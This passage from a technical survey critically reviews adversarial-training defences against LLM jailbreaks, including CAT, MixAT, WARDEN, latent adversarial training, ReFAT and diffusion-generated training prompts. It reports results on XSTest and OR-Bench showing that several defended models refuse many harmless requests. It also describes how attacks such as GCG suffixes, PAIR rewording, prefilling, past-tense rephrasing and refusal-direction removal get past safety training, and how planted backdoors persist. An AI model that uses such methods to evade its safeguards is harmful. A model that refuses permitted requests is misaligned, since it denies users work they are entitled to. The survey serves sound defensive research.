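The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. O means "up to a constant factor". The training radius ε appears in the denominator, so for a given embedding matrix, a larger radius lowers the upper bound on the error. Training against altered embeddings can therefore protect this model against altered inputs.

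Because of the fourth powers, a small radius has very little effect. If σ_min is 1, a radius of 0.5 lowers the first term by about 6%, and a radius of 2 lowers it by about 94%.

The formula also shows that some of the protection comes from the model responding less to its prompt. In Fu and Wang's solution for the trained model, the prediction shrinks towards zero as the radius ε grows, and at a very large radius the model largely ignores its prompt. The final O(1) term does not shrink, and in the proof it equals twice the error of a model that always predicts zero. A chatbot that refuses every request is robust in the same way, so the theory is consistent with the loss of usefulness seen in practice, although Fu and Wang do not draw this conclusion.

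The result leaves much unproved, even for the simple model. Fu and Wang solve an easier training problem whose loss is an upper bound on the loss of the real one. Their theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and that bound can fall while the error stays the same. The singular values also depend on training, so they may change with ε.

Fu and Wang link the bound to real language models by analogy: real models also obtain their embeddings by multiplying by a matrix, and CAT also trains on perturbed embeddings. But a real model has dozens of nonlinear layers, its attackers choose from a fixed list of tokens, and a harmful answer is not a numerical error. The bound is therefore a possible explanation that holds in a simplified case, which is weaker than Fu and Wang's claim that it "clearly explains" why CAT works.

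### ER-CAT: a regulariser drawn from the theory

The bound is lower when none of the embedding matrix's singular values is very large or very small. Fu and Wang turned this into a training method, ER-CAT, by adding a penalty to the CAT loss:

L_ER-CAT = L_CAT + γ · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and γ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pulls the singular values towards their average, and in experiments it made them somewhat more uniform.

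The table compares CAT and ER-CAT on six models. The attack success rate is the mean over six text attacks, and the win rate measures answer quality, as described above.

| Model | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
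| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT did not improve both robustness and usefulness on any model. Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers but became slightly easier to attack. Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 became harder to attack but lost a little quality. Llama-3.1 did worse on both measures, with a large drop in quality. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better, which is reasonable for Vicuna and Llama-2 but not for all six models.

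ER-CAT also differs from CAT in the weight it gives the adversarial part of the loss, which was 0.1 rather than 0.5. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness. Varying γ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, and the paper reports no run that used the lower weight without the penalty. The experiments therefore can't show how much the penalty contributed, and they provide little support for the theory behind it.

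These success rates are averages over five answers to each prompt. GCG succeeded in 12.6% of attempts on the CAT version of Vicuna, but for 31% of requests at least one of the five answers was harmful. The defence would therefore be considerably weaker against an attacker who can keep trying.

### MixAT: perturbing reworded requests

CAT's weakness against PAIR suggests that small shifts around the original request do not prepare a model for a thorough rewording. MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, therefore starts from text that has already been reworded:

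x̂ = E(x′) + δ, with x′ a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The rewordings come from PAP, a technique in which a language model writes persuasive paraphrases using 40 strategies. By default, half of the training batches use perturbed paraphrases and the other half use perturbed original requests. The rest of the loss is the same as in CAT.

Dékány and colleagues tested the result with plain harmful requests and six kinds of text attack. They also counted how many of 40 requests drew a harmful answer in at least one of these tests. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B.

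| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases without perturbations | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

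CAT protects well against suffixes but poorly against rewording, while training on paraphrases does the reverse. MixAT protects against both. Adding GCG suffixes to the training data closes most of the remaining gap in protection, but raises the estimated cost from about $11 to $80.

The "at least one" measure changes the assessment of CAT most, because an attacker who tried all the methods would have succeeded on 70% of requests, even though several of the individual rates are low. That figure is uncertain, since it comes from only 40 requests and the attacks involve chance. Two repeats on the same CAT model gave 40% and 55%, while MixAT's results ranged only from 12.5% to 17.5%. In a test on 240 requests that left out GCG and human-written jailbreaks, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

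MixAT benefits from combining paraphrasing and perturbation in the same example, not just from having more varied data. Dékány and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases and perturbed requests as separate examples, trying nine proportions of paraphrases for each method. On average, at least one attack succeeded on about 38% of requests when the two were separate and on about 14% when they were combined. Updating the attacks as the model changes during training also helps. When all the training attacks were prepared in advance against the original model, that rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

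Training Zephyr with MixAT also costs less than with CAT, about $11 compared with $20, because MixAT uses 300 training steps instead of 760. The shorter schedule does not explain MixAT's robustness, since for 75% of requests, at least one attack still succeeded against a model trained with CAT on the same schedule.

The increase in needless refusals is much less consistent. After MixAT training, Zephyr answered 74% of XSTest requests, but Llama-3-8B answered 40% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 47.2%. Both of those models had answered at least 98% before training. After CAT training, Qwen2.5 answered slightly fewer requests than with MixAT, at 42%, but Llama-3-8B answered more, at 48.4%. Three training runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random seed gave 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. A developer would need to train several versions and test each for over-refusal before choosing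 one.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. MixAT uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights in place and learns a separate set of changes to add to them. Multiplying these changes by a number below 1 weakens the defence and restores some usefulness. Dékány and colleagues found that values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness on Zephyr with little loss on their benchmarks.

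### WARDEN: giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the examples in a batch, so the average can be low even if the model fails badly on a few attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. WARDEN leaves the attacks unchanged and can be added to any of the three methods.

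WARDEN considers every way of reweighting the batch that stays within a distance η of equal weights, and trains on the one that makes the loss highest. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This problem has a simpler equivalent form:

minimise over θ and λ ≥ 0: λη + (λ + κ) · log[ (1/B) · Σ exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ) ]

Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i, B is the number of harmful examples in the batch, λ is a variable, and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the gradient, example i has a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ / (λ + κ)), so a smaller λ concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss.

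A batch of four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 has an ordinary average loss of 2. For this batch, the table shows the weights and the second part of the objective, without λη, at several values of λ + κ.

| λ + κ | Weight of each easy example | Weight of the hard example | Log-sum-exp term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 33.2% | 2.16 |
| 4.3 | 18.1% | 45.8% | 2.40 |
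| 1 | 1.7% | 94.8% | 3.67 |

The limit η determines which row applies. If η is 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues often use, the best λ + κ for this batch is about 4.3. The hard example then counts for nearly half of the update instead of a quarter. One version of WARDEN recalculates λ this way at every step, and another learns it gradually along with the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models. The table shows the largest improvement and the largest drawbacks. The attack success rate is an average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The harmless requests are the 40 from the original CAT paper.

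| Model | Training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.12% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ recalculated | 20.63% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.62% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ recalculated | 12.13% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.25% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ recalculated | 4.5% | 100% |
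| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ learned | 0% | 65% |

On Mistral, WARDEN halved the attack success rate, and the model still answered almost as many harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the version that stopped every attack also refused 35% of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the main exception to their good results. But Zephyr refused even more, and in discussing it they mention only the improvement in robustness. It refused more than half of a set of requests as innocuous as asking for a story when λ was recalculated, and 45% when λ was learned.

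Both Zephyr failures involved CAPO, which does not train on ordinary requests. A plausible reason is that WARDEN concentrates on the harmful examples that are hardest to refuse, and CAPO has no utility term to counteract this. However, CAPO with WARDEN caused no such problem on Mistral or Llama-2, and the Llama-3 failure involved CAT, which has a utility term.

The gain on Mistral also depended heavily on how λ was set. With λ fixed at 5, the average attack success rate was 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN. If the weights alone were responsible, this mild reweighting should have given a result between those of equal weights and strong reweighting. Some of the difference may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

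The four kinds of attack in these tests do not include any, such as PAIR and PAP, in which a language model rewords the request. WARDEN's low averages therefore do not show how well it protects against rewording. In Dékány and colleagues' experiments, PAIR and PAP were the attacks that CAT resisted least well.

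## Latent adversarial training: hardening a model against altered hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden states instead of its input embeddings and trains the model to behave well anyway. Researchers first used it on image classifiers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Later that year, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that newer methods use as their baseline. LAT makes text jailbreaks much less successful and can remove backdoors that ordinary training leaves in place. But it can make a model far less useful, and it trains on hidden states that no prompt can produce.

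### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues treat a language model as two functions. The early part, f, turns a prompt x into hidden states f(x), and the late part, g, turns those into probabilities for the answer. The attack adds a perturbation δ between them:

p(answer | x, δ) = g( f(x) + δ )

If f contained only the embedding lookup, this would be the same as perturbing input embeddings, as CAT does.

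Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which make the correct answer r as unlikely as possible:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: −log p(r | x, δ) ]

For a harmful request, r is a refusal. The attack can succeed by making the model comply, but also by making it write nonsense.

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted attacks, which aim at a particular harmful answer y:

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: log p(y | x, δ)

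In the jailbreak experiments the attack also pushes down the probability of the refusal. The training step then holds δ* fixed and minimises

−log p(r | x, δ*) − log(1 − p(y | x, δ*)) + utility term

This is R2D2's three-part loss. The attacker and the model have opposing objectives but slightly different losses, so this is only loosely a min-max problem.

PGD finds the perturbation, which changes only the hidden states of the prompt's tokens. Perturbing several layers at once, each with its own radius, usually worked better than perturbing one, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose four layers spread evenly through the network.

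They also compared training against targeted and untargeted attacks on Llama-3-8B. Untargeted training harmed general performance less, and the resulting model was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most jailbreaks. It was much less robust against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

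The jailbreak experiment compared LAT with a refusal training baseline, which uses the same loss without perturbations. LAT perturbed both the input embeddings and the hidden states. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, scored by StrongREJECT's judge. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
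| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original model was 8.9% with StrongREJECT's judge and 54.0% with HarmBench's, although the methods compared similarly under both. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand.

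The experiments don't show how much the hidden-state perturbations contributed. On Llama-2-7B, a version trained with perturbations only to the input embeddings reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, so adding hidden-state perturbations could lower these rates by at most 4.3 percentage points. The Llama-3 test had no embedding-only version for comparison. The compute saving over R2D2 is clearer, since LAT needed about a 36th of the GPU time.

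The second experiment is better evidence for LAT. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model during training to make a secret trigger phrase switch on unwanted behaviour. It is hard to remove because the developer doesn't know the trigger and can't include it in the training prompts. But if the trigger works by putting the model into a certain internal state, an attack on hidden states may find a perturbation with the same effect.

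Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors that led to harmful answers. They fine-tuned each model with and without LAT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate reward model scored how safe the answers were. Four models originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6 when the trigger was present. They scored between −8.7 and −1.3 after DPO alone, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after DPO with LAT. On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while adding LAT largely removed it.

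The trigger still seems to have some effect, since the model that scored 0.0 with its trigger scored 3.9 without it. The paper reports that LAT lowers MMLU scores by less than one percentage point, but its results include one drop of 2.3 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survive safety training. They knew roughly what the unwanted behaviour was and tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues, using untargeted attacks, found that both LAT and embedding-space training could strengthen a backdoor in some settings.

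The third experiment added LAT to existing unlearning methods. One test measured how much knowledge of Harry Potter a model's text revealed when the prompt contained a summary of the series. The original Llama-2-7B scored 0.575, a version that had unlearned the books scored 0.116, and a version that had unlearned them with LAT scored 0.039. LAT lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

The other test used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Zephyr-7B originally scored 62.5%. A method that makes the unwanted text less likely reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained the models on two of the forgotten examples for up to 20 steps, and the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT hid the knowledge more thoroughly, but most of it was still easy to restore. Che and colleagues similarly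 conclude that even defences designed to resist tampering can be easy to undo.

### Removing the refusal direction

Most of LAT's cost comes from searching for perturbations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the search with a simple calculation. Their method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on one direction in the hidden states. The direction is the difference between two averages:

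r = mean h(harmful prompts) − mean h(harmless prompts)

Here r stands for this direction and not for the refusal text. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the perturbation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along it:

h ← h − r̂ (r̂ · h)

For example, if r̂ is (1, 0), the hidden state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). During training, the model has to learn to refuse harmful requests even when this signal is missing. Because the direction shifts as the weights change, ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

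Yu and colleagues chose this perturbation because text jailbreaks seem to have a similar effect. In three models, four kinds of jailbreak moved hidden states away from the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. Restoring the missing component while the model answered made all four kinds of jailbreak far less successful.

They also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst possible perturbation, but their evidence is weak. They compared it only with 99 random vectors, which is a much easier test than a comparison with PGD. The printed formula for this test also adds the direction instead of removing it, and its "safety" score falls as refusal becomes more likely.

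The table compares defences on Llama-3-8B. Success rates are averages over three judges, and the last column gives forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | XSTest requests answered | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | none |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 11 / 11 |
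| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT did best against PAIR, while LAT did best against GCG. ReFAT also had a large lead when the refusal direction was removed, which is unsurprising because it trains on that attack. ReFAT needs about a ninth as many total passes as CAT or LAT, and about a thousandth as many as R2D2. Yu and colleagues report that it needs 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, but they count only forward passes.

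The comparison with LAT is imperfect because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri's group had already released instead of training their own on the same data. The high XSTest scores should also be read with some caution because ReFAT's training data included 150 other XSTest prompts.

ReFAT's remaining failures often involved GCG suffixes that pushed the model into another language or into slang. The prompts that define the refusal direction are in ordinary English, so the direction may not cover these cases.

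### Training without prescribed harmful answers

LAT normally finds one perturbation per request, aimed at one harmful answer, and ReFAT always removes one direction. Real jailbreaks produce more varied behaviour, such as role-play, code or answers in other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this limitation "behavioral narrowness" and proposes a method that looks for many different perturbations at once, without specifying any harmful answer.

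The method adds a set of vectors v₁ to v_K, one at a time, to the hidden states at an early layer. It then measures how each one changes the hidden states at a later layer, averaged over harmful requests:

cₖ = E[ h_late(x, with vₖ) − h_late(x) ]

These average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.41 if they are identical. Averaging over requests also favours vectors that have the same effect on every request.

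This objective works without referring to harm because the model initially refuses these requests, so a large change in its behaviour often means that it complies. The outer step then trains the model to refuse under every vector while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The table shows averages of the paper's individual results for its seven text jailbreaks. The scores come from StrongREJECT's judge and run from 0 to 100, with lower being safer. The numbers in brackets are the percentages of requests refused on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

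| Model | No defence | LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 (5.6%) | 10.2 (21.5%) | 8.9 (16.7%) | 4.1 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 (10.0%) | 6.6 (38.4%) | 7.2 (29.9%) | 4.2 (19.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 (1.2%) | 12.7 (4.7%) | 12.1 (3.6%) | 5.3 (4.2%) |

The largest gain was against a jailbreak that disguises requests as code. On Qwen2.5, LAT lowered the jailbreak's score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while target-free training lowered it to 6.3. A further test on that model supports the explanation that variety matters. Training with the 64 most different vectors worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted vector.

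The refusal figures may be less reliable because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench. Even so, the new method nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama-3 refused.

### Cheaper training and surrogate attacks

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, try to reduce the computation LAT needs while keeping the search. They estimate that eight steps of PGD take about two thirds of that computation, so they search on a surrogate, a smaller copy of the model with 25% of the feed-forward neurons removed. They then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model.

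To save memory, the method also freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank correction, which can change a hidden state in just a few directions. This correction has to cover many tokens, because attention lets later layers draw on earlier tokens that were left uncorrected. On the small model Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token of an adversarial suffix, and 26% of the time when it covered 20 tokens.

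Together, the changes reduced computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but the reduction was smallest for the largest model. The table shows the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Computation saved | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 31% | 14% | 33% |

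That is a considerable loss of robustness for a modest saving. The choice of surrogate also matters a lot. On Pythia, removing half of the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%, and removing a random 25% raised it to 95%. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unclear whether the method would preserve a chatbot's refusals.

### Comparison with a sparse-autoencoder defence

LAT sets the balance between safety and usefulness during training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) proposes an alternative, CC-Delta, that developers can adjust after training. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Changing selected features is meant to disturb unrelated abilities less than changing the whole hidden state would.

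CC-Delta compares the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same words inside a jailbreak template. It selects the features that change consistently and shifts them back while the model runs. For any fixed setting, this amounts to adding one vector to the hidden states, so the model's weights don't change.

The table gives safety and usefulness scores out of 100 for 12 jailbreaks. Usefulness is the average of fluency, instruction-following and MMLU scores. In the limited setting of CC-Delta, none of the three may fall by more than 10 points.

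| Model | Original | LAT | CC-Delta, limited | CC-Delta, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

On Qwen, LAT was safer and more useful than the limited version of CC-Delta. On Llama-3.1, LAT reduced the model's instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta achieved similar safety on Llama with much less damage. That must refer to intermediate settings, since the unlimited setting in the table was slightly worse than LAT on both measures.

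The Llama result also looks very different from Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, in which LAT cost Llama-3 only 2.5 points on MMLU. The training objective that Assogba and colleagues give for LAT has no utility term, which could explain the damage if the formula is complete. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that LAT is hard to tune. In the comparison, LAT also had about twice as much training data. The result shows that LAT can badly damage a model, but not that sparse features are generally better.

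### Hidden states that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a typical steering vector to a model's hidden states almost surely produces states that no prompt can produce. Prompts can produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space, so a shifted state has essentially no chance of matching one exactly. Even with a vector chosen to force a match at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next.

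The proof covers only exact matches, so it would apply even to a shift too small to affect the answer. The experiments are more informative. On three open-weight models, Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce the shifted states. Even the nearest matches were far from those states, and the prompts did not reproduce the altered behaviour. The researchers conclude that a successful attack on hidden states is not evidence that a text attack exists.

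LAT may therefore spend some of a model's capacity on threats that users can't pose. Casper and colleagues had already acknowledged that some hidden states can't come from real inputs, but they regard this as an advantage because developers can't search all possible prompts, and a broader search of hidden states may expose faults that some unknown prompt would also trigger. They state that they are not trying to stop an attacker who can change hidden states.

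The backdoor experiment is the best evidence for their view, because training on artificial states weakened the response to real text triggers that the researchers had not used. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) relies on the same kind of generalization. It applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests.

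The case for LAT is weaker for ordinary jailbreaks. Embedding perturbations alone achieved most of the protection on Llama-2, and ReFAT, which uses a single direction that real jailbreaks are known to affect, did better than LAT against PAIR. In Casper and colleagues' tests, LAT's advantage over input-level training was large for images but only about 1% for a text classifier.

LAT doesn't reliably protect against changes to hidden states either. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-2-7B and then removed each model's own refusal direction. The LAT version then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a version with embedding-space training. The difference between LAT and the original could be chance, but embedding-space training was clearly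 better. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model. This concentration may have made refusal easier to remove.

In a small experiment relevant to whether perturbations should resemble natural hidden states, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the perturbations to match the directions in which real hidden states vary most. In the Harry Potter test with a summary in the prompt, this version of LAT improved the score only from 0.130 to 0.119, whereas ordinary LAT had improved it from 0.116 to 0.039. Unlike ordinary LAT, the rescaled version didn't lower the MMLU score. Unnatural perturbations may therefore cause both the benefit and the damage, but the researchers also changed which weights they trained, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

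## Distributional adversarial training: a diffusion model that writes the training prompts

CAT and LAT both search for harmful vectors around a fixed collection of requests. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this collection is too narrow, and that simple rewordings therefore still get past hardened models. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to write new training prompts and adds CAT's perturbations to them. DAT did much better than earlier methods in their tests, but nearly all of its lead came from one attack, which uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training.

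### Too few prompts, or too weak a search

Hu and colleagues set out to explain a failure best known from an experiment with verb tenses. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts at each. R2D2, the model hardened against text suffixes, complied with 23% of the direct requests and 98% of the reworded ones, as judged by GPT-4. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the figures were 21% and 56%.

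Questions about the future succeeded against R2D2 94% of the time, so the past tense was probably not the main problem. R2D2 had learned to refuse commands, and any rewording as a question may have been enough to get past this. The experiment included no models trained with CAT or LAT, so it doesn't show that training on perturbed vectors leaves the same gap. Tense does matter for other models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that the models it covers responded safely to 57.2% of queries about the future and only 15.6% of those about the past.

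The evidence on translation is more mixed. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards when translated into languages with little training data. But in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried translation on three small open-weight models and measured a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria. Of the 50 answers they read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

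Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to one of two errors in adversarial training. The approximation error arises because a finite set of training prompts covers few of the ways people might ask for something. The optimisation error arises because the search around each prompt may miss the worst perturbation. More PGD steps can reduce the optimisation error, but they do not address kinds of prompt missing from the training set.

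They make a related distinction between data-specific and model-specific weaknesses. A data-specific prompt would plausibly precede a harmful answer in ordinary text. Models learn from much the same text, so such a prompt should work on many of them. A model-specific prompt is unlikely in ordinary text but happens to work on a particular model, as GCG suffixes often do.

The simplest way to fix a known gap in the training data is to add the missing prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. The success rate of the past-tense attack fell from 74% to 0%, but the model's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests. This method only works once someone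 has found the gap, whereas a generator might also produce prompts that nobody had thought of.

### Generators that write text

Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a language model to write a readable suffix for any harmful request. Leaving out the weights on individual tokens, the objective for a suffix q is

minimise over q: −log p(y | x ⊕ q) − λ · log p_base(q | x)

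The first term makes the harmful answer y likely. In the second, p_base is the probability an ordinary language model assigns to the suffix, so this term favours readable text, and λ sets how much readability counts. Training alternates between searching for suffixes that do well on this objective and teaching the generator to imitate them. For a target with 7 billion parameters, training took about 16 hours. The generator then produced each suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and similar methods, which search for each suffix separately, took more than 20 minutes per suffix.

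Paulus and colleagues also used the same generator for defence. They generated 2,000 prompts each for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the models to refuse them. Before this training, at least one of six attempts succeeded for 81.8% of unseen requests on Vicuna and 93.3% on Mistral. After it, those rates fell to 3.8% and 1.9%, while MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.3 points.

Those low rates are for a generator whose prompts the models had already been trained on. When the researchers retrained the generator against the hardened models, its success rate was roughly a third of what it had been against the originals, so the hardening clearly helped, but much less than the first test suggested.

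Several of the same researchers later trained the attacker and the defender together in AdvGame, a system described in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). The attacker rewords both harmful and harmless requests. It earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so provoking gibberish earns no reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, this training reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2% and GCG's from 61.6% to 25.3%.

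AdvGame also provides mixed evidence on whether the generator has to keep improving. In one run, the generator learned only the required output format and got no better at jailbreaking. The defender's failure rate on one collection of jailbreaks was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the generator did improve. On HarmBench's jailbreaks, the two rates were almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

Other work, such as *LatentBreak* (2025), has used a model's internal vectors to produce readable jailbreak prompts.

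### How DAT makes its training prompts

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt with an answer but is poorly suited to working back from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. Given an answer and a blank space before it, the model can propose prompts that fit. DAT uses a diffusion model called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, in three steps:

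1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training data, LLaDA writes 1,000 prompts that fit a given harmful answer.
2. The model to be hardened responds to every prompt, and StrongREJECT's judge scores the responses. The 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour go into the training set, 1,600 in all.
3. CAT trains the model on these prompts, perturbing their input embeddings at each step.

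The training objective is

minimise over θ: E_y E_x [ max over δ: log p(y | E(x) + δ) − log p(r | E(x) + δ) ] + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The averages are over harmful answers y and over prompts x that the diffusion model generates for them. The brackets contain CAT's away and toward terms, where r is again a refusal. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model p₀ and the trained model p on ordinary conversations, and it penalises changes in everyday behaviour.

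Hu and colleagues also removed the cut-offs on CAT's loss and set no effective limit on the perturbation radius, so only the number of search steps constrains the attack. They made the same changes to the CAT models they used for comparison, so those models differ from the original CAT models.

Unlike AdvGame's attacker, LLaDA does not learn from the model it is attacking. The filter is the only part of prompt generation that depends on that model. Filtering also takes considerable compute, because the model has to answer 100,000 prompts for the filter to keep 1,600.

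### A bound on the generator's error

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts is nearly as good as training on real ones if the generator is accurate enough:

|R_real − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

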